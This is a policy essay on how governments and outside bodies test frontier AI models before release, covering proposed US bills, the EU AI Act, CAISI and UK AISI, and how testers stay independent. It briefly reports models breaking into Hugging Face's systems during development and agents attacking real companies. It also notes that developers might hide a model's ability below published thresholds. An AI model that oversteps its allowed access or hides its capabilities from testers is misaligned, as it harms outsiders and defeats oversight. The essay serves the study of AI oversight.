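The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. One of the sponsors called the bill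 "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests. Its main drawback is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the time horizon for cyber tasks keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, the horizon will grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

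Developers are also trying to shape the law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which later leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

| Arrangement | Who must submit a model, and when | Who tests, and with what access | What can follow a bad result |
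|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Nobody; developers may share a model before release | AISI, with the access the developer allows | AISI informs the developer and officials |
| US order | Nobody; those taking part give up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | The NSA and other agencies, using a classified cyber benchmark | Early access for defenders |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, when the Commission demands access | Developers and their external evaluators; the Commission or its experts can demand source code | Restriction or withdrawal; fines for breaking the rules |
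| SB 53 | Nobody; developers publish a report at release | Developers, with outsiders optional | Publication; fines only for breaking the law's rules |
| FRONTIER (proposed) | The largest developers, through ongoing assessment | Licensed private assessors | An emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR (proposed) | Developers of advanced models, before release | Private verification organisations | The government refuses approval |
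| SAFE (proposed) | Frontier developers, before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks the model |

### Government testers

The case for using government staff is strongest when testing depends on classified information, such as information about weapons. Government testers also don't rely on fees from the developer. The usual objection is that a government may not be able to hire enough of these testers.

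The staffing needed to test the largest developers' models looks manageable. Suppose five companies each release six important models a year, and each test occupies ten people for four weeks. That makes 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 full-time staff working 45 weeks a year. Testing a monthly update from each company as well would bring the total to about 80 staff. These figures are invented, but AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. It is harder to find people with rare combinations of skills, such as virology and machine learning, whom the developers also want to hire.

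Government testers can make mistakes too, and under the American order few outsiders could spot them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. This would be a good way to check a classified benchmark, since the assessors could see the questions without the government publishing them.

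### Accredited private assessors

Supporters of private assessors expect them to adapt faster than a government department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that FRONTIER would draw on private specialists' expertise, capacity and competition, while the Commerce Department would set the conditions for a licence. A Carnegie Endowment expert quoted by Capitol Releases also thought federal third-party evaluation could build capacity quickly.

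The value of licensing assessors depends on what they are required to do. Under the Obernolte-Trahan bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, an assessor judges whether a developer's safety framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, and a separate auditor checks that the company does follow it. Both could do their jobs well without ever trying to make the model do something dangerous. Verification could therefore fall short of the independent crash test to which the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares it. A law meant to provide that kind of test should require testing of the model itself and specify the access and time that assessors get.

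Developers that choose and pay their own assessors may also look for lenient ones. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of FRONTIER would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the assessors remained independent. The regulator could go further by assigning an assessor to each developer and collecting the fee itself.

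### Developers under inspection

In the third design, developers do most of the testing and outsiders inspect their work. The United States is now trying a voluntary version. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

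The accord is still nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, but on 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. They are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are due about a month before the standards they are supposed to check, so they could use that time to help write them. A Chinese report on the meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

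Inspection takes little work because inspectors can repeat just a sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports 100 results and inspectors choose ten at random to repeat. If 20 of the results are wrong, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%. Sampling can therefore catch a generally careless or dishonest company, but it will probably miss a single false result, even an important one. It also can't reveal a danger the developer never tested for.

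The three designs can work together. Developers could run the full set of tests, private assessors could repeat a random sample and every test whose result falls near a danger threshold, and government staff could focus on dangers that require classified knowledge. The government would also need the right to run any test itself, because otherwise it would depend on developers and assessors to notice that something was missing.

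### Delay and cost

Developers' most immediate objection is that testing delays releases. The American window of up to 30 days and the Code's 20 business days are both about a month. But outside testing can run while a developer finishes its own checks. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the release, so a test of roughly this length already fits into a release schedule. If testing were compulsory for all competitors, no company would fall behind the others by waiting for the testers.

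A law has to state what happens if the testers miss their deadline. If the release can go ahead anyway, a government could make the duty meaningless by underfunding the testers. If it can't, underfunding them would turn the duty into a ban on releases. One compromise is to let the release go ahead unless the testers have already found a specific danger, in which case they get one short extension to investigate it.

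Some of the necessary methods also don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. Legislators could require access and incident reports now, and set a pass mark only once testers can justify one.

The cost of testing is easiest to defend for the largest companies. In July, the top tier of FRONTIER began at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and a $5 million test would be 0.05% of that. The June draft covered much smaller companies because it applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A high threshold spares small companies the cost of testing, but it also exempts any that make a dangerous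 model. The regulator could run cheap automated tests on smaller developers' models and require a full test only if the results are worrying.

### Duplicate national tests

A model's release would have to wait more than four months if five governments each tested it for 20 business days, one after another, but only four weeks if they all tested it at the same time. The September dispute was partly about the order of testing, because the White House wanted American officials to finish before the British began.

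Governments could avoid most of the duplication by accepting each other's routine tests. Britain and the United States tested two models jointly in 2024. However, in the international network's first exercise, American and British scores for the same model on the same test differed by more than nine points because the institutes used different instructions. Governments would therefore have to agree on a method before accepting each other's scores. Some duplication is also useful, since a second team with its own methods may find what the first one missed. The institutes could share the standard automated tests and divide the slower expert work between them.

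Compulsory testing is hardest to apply to foreign open-weight models, because a government may have no legal hold over the developer.

### Models that nobody releases

Tests before release come too late to prevent harm that a model causes during development, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Developers can fairly reply that research models change constantly, most never reach a customer, and pausing to test each version would halt the research.

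A law can avoid this problem by tying the test to what the developer plans to do next with the model. SAFE would require a test before internal deployment, which is when a company's staff start using a model for their work. A narrower rule could require one before a developer gives a model access to the internet or lets it write code for the company without close supervision. SB 53 and the July version of FRONTIER instead require large developers to tell officials about catastrophic risks from internal use.

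European law is less clear. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the companies' testing beyond the law's reach, The Next Web reported in October.

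The text of the Act supports two replies. The first is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act probably means planned trials, and the developers had not planned these attacks. The second, stronger reply is that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt, though it may not apply to a model that the company never puts on the market. The EU could settle this by amending the exclusion so that it no longer covers tests of models with systemic risk.

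## Keeping the tester independent and its findings public

Even when testers have full access to a model, the public may not believe what they report. Someone who trusts neither the government nor the developer will want to know who could have changed the finding and whether anyone outside could have caught a mistake. It also helps if the tester has a record of publishing results that its own government or the developers disliked. In 2026 the US centre, now called CAISSI, gave such a person little evidence for judging its findings.

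### The US centre in 2026

In April the Trump administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). He resigned in July, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

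In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

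The Associated Press article on ABC News added in November that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously.

The same article said the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is an overstatement. NIST's publication list shows assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) after the June instruction. The centre also helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which asks developers to share incident information publicly. In November it released draft guidance on uplift studies, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

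The list's most recent evaluation devoted to an American model dates from 2024, so the June instruction can't fully explain the lack of newer ones. The Miami Herald reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public has seen only a few. The centre's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

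A government that promotes American AI has an interest in reporting that Chinese models lag behind. The reports may well be accurate, and the one on GLM-5.2 includes some praise. But a sceptic can't tell whether the centre would publish an equally unfavourable finding about an American company. Its remit, published by NIST, includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. NIST's March slides (2026) also list wider AI adoption among the centre's aims.

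The need for secrecy doesn't explain everything the centre has left out. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The centre was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI Action Plan, and the findings would hardly help an attacker.

### Money and closeness to the president

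The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 because it included half of a two-year government loan, and put the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

A tester with little money will find it harder to stay independent. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, $10 million pays for 33 of them for a year and leaves almost nothing for computing. The tester would then have to rely more on developers for computing power, software and advice.

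Specialists can also earn more at the companies they would be testing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is a practical way to hire, but someone on a two-year tour may be testing their next employer. The centre could require staff to declare job talks, and could bar them from testing companies they have recently left or hope to join. A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

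Critics of the White House arrangement worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The formal change is smaller than it sounds because the centre's superiors in the Commerce Department already answer to the president. The informality is more worrying, because a White House official could ask for a change by telephone, which may leave no record for Congress or a court to examine later.

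Others argue that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An independent tester can't protect anyone if decision-makers ignore it, and events earlier in the year give this argument some support. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the Commerce Department blocked access to Mythos and Fable, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened. The outcome depended mostly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

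Britain's institute, AISI, also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. Yet AISI has published unflattering results about named American models and an account of its own failures in the July incident. A tester can therefore work closely with a government leader and still publish embarrassing findings. The US centre could, for example, give the White House its results early but keep the right to publish a summary on a fixed date without anyone's approval.

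### Setting the standard and judging the model

Under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that outside experts therefore could not catch an error. For instance, a faulty task in the benchmark might cause a model to fall below the threshold, and outsiders would see neither the task nor the score. The director could also move the threshold after seeing an inconvenient result.

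The NSA also has interests of its own. It breaks into foreign computers and protects American ones, so it may want to use a model's hacking ability or keep quiet about a flaw the model finds. This is a good reason to have someone else check its tests, though it doesn't mean the NSA would falsify one.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. This resembles the way government agencies approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, because a company currently can't tell why it was accepted or refused.

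The assessors would add time and expense, which the federation considers manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. If ten assessors spent four weeks repeating each of 30 tests a year, at $300,000 per full-time post, the work would cost about $8 million, almost as much as the US centre's annual appropriation. Repeating a random tenth of the tests would cost less than $1 million but could easily miss a single bad test. The assessors would also have to work at the same time as the NSA, because two four-week tests in a row would not fit the order's 30-day window.

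The proposal separates the assessors from AI developers, but only partly from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors, and several of the proposed centres already work with the agencies they would be checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that such a centre's long partnership with an agency keeps it aligned with government priorities, while its independent status allows objective analysis. These two aims could conflict, and assessors would be more convincing if they could report a disagreement directly to Congress.

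The government could also let outsiders judge the standard without seeing the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing the thresholds that trigger a review. Experts could debate whether a threshold is too high or too low, and developers would know roughly whether their models would trigger a review. A developer might try to keep its model's score just below a published threshold, so the testers would still need to check for hidden ability.

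### An institute that needs the companies it tests

AISI has more money than the US centre and publishes far more, but it can't require a developer to give it a model. Its access to new American models was in doubt for 17 days in the autumn, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI can no longer take developers' goodwill for granted.

Dependence on goodwill could also affect AISI's findings even when access is working well. Staff who fear losing access to the next model might soften a report, delay it or leave out a company's name. There is no public evidence that they have, and AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are evidence against it. But readers can judge only the findings that AISI has published, and other findings often appear in documents written by the developer. Transformer noted that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable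 both listed vulnerabilities found by AISI, but neither listed any found by the US centre. It's good that the companies disclosed them, but a company chooses how to describe its own weaknesses.

AISI could publish a register of every important new model, showing whether it asked for access, what it received and when. Developers that refused access would then lose some public trust. The register would also show which models AISI had tested without publishing a result. Developers might respond by cooperating less, so AISI would do better to start the register for all of them on an agreed date than to expose one company after a quarrel.

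AISI can also become less dependent on AI companies by doing work that needs no early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it support Britain's private testing firms and do more research in areas such as verification, where a country other than the two AI superpowers could act as an honest broker. AISI would then be useful even when a company refused it early access. This work wouldn't replace testing before release, which can find a weakness before attackers have the model.

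### What to publish and what to withhold

The US road safety agency publishes its crash-test data, so buyers can compare cars without relying on the manufacturers. AI evaluations could be useful in the same way, but unlike crash footage, a transcript of a successful jailbreak can serve as instructions. An institute needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, whereas the agency can buy a car from a dealer. The developer can also change the model a week after the test.

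An institute can still publish a good deal without helping attackers:

| Subject | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model version, which safeguards were on, and what the developer refused | Login details and weaknesses in the developer's security |
| Time | The dates of the test and the number of working days | The timing of a future secret test |
| Method | The kinds of task, number of attempts, scoring rule and computing limit | Questions that reveal classified knowledge or would let a developer train for the test |
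| Result | The overall finding, its uncertainty and what the test left out | Working attacks, dangerous protocols and unrepaired jailbreaks |
| Influence | Who saw the draft and what kinds of change they requested | Names of staff or sources whom publication would endanger |

The US centre has already shown that much of this is possible. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the topics of a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests without printing the requests, and gives even less detail about its biology questions. It also states which model version the testers ran and how they checked their setup against the developer's results.

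The report compares GLM-5.2 with three American models on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The centre completed this report a month after officials told it to stop publishing, so the administration evidently considers some scores for American models safe enough to release. But all three American models were already in use outside their developers, and the case for secrecy is stronger before a model's release.

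An institute should decide what it will publish before it sees the result. If it publishes reassuring results and says nothing after alarming ones, people will learn to treat silence as a warning, and attackers will know which models to target. Publishing the same kind of short summary on a fixed schedule, whatever the result, would avoid this. If a finding is too dangerous to summarise, the institute could announce that it has withheld something under a rule that also covers routine secrets, and set a date to review the decision.

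It can also make a secret report harder to rewrite later. When the testers finish, the institute publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. Changing even one word changes the code, and the code doesn't reveal the report. An inspector with security clearance can later recalculate the code to check that the text hasn't changed. The hash covers only the finished version, so the inspector would also need the earlier drafts to see whether someone had toned down the finding.

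Outside experts may also be able to check private tests without copying them. According to NIST, the US centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without directly seeing it. An institute could use such software to let an outside team rerun its scoring while keeping the questions on government servers.

### Who can check the tester

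Legislators from both American parties have objected to the halt in publication. In a June letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify why two directors were removed, reports were blocked and testing agreements disappeared from the department's website. Such letters put questions on the record, but officials can ignore them.

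Congress can do more through funding and legislation. A House committee has unanimously advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Transformer reported that the bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Congress could go further by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its findings by a deadline or explain to cleared legislators why it hasn't.

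Foreign institutes can test the same model and may be willing to publish findings that another government would prefer to keep quiet. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested a model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published the number of attempts on a cyber range, the token limit and a warning that their overall estimate rested on a single benchmark. AISI's involvement makes it less likely that American officials wrote the result they wanted. But two teams working together can share a mistake, so separate tests would be a stronger check. The partners must also be willing to disagree in public, which is harder when one depends on the other country's companies for access to models.

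Non-profit evaluators such as METR don't answer to a minister, and in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three very different estimates instead of choosing the most convenient one. These evaluators still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and they usually can't see the classified information behind a government's conclusion. They are most useful as a check on open-weight models, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat a public test. For example, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's own report, without explaining the difference. An outside team could run the test to find out whether a change in the setup was responsible. To test a closed American model with its safeguards off, the team would need the developer's help.

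Independent researchers can test the public versions of closed models, but they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they try to get past the safeguards. Stanford HAI published a call for "safe harbors" to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. A safe-harbor law could protect researchers who attack only their own accounts or practice systems, report dangerous flaws privately and give the developer time to fix them. It shouldn't excuse someone whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer, since even AISI failed to keep its agents away from real people. It wouldn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, but it would let researchers publish evidence that a government's reassuring finding was wrong.
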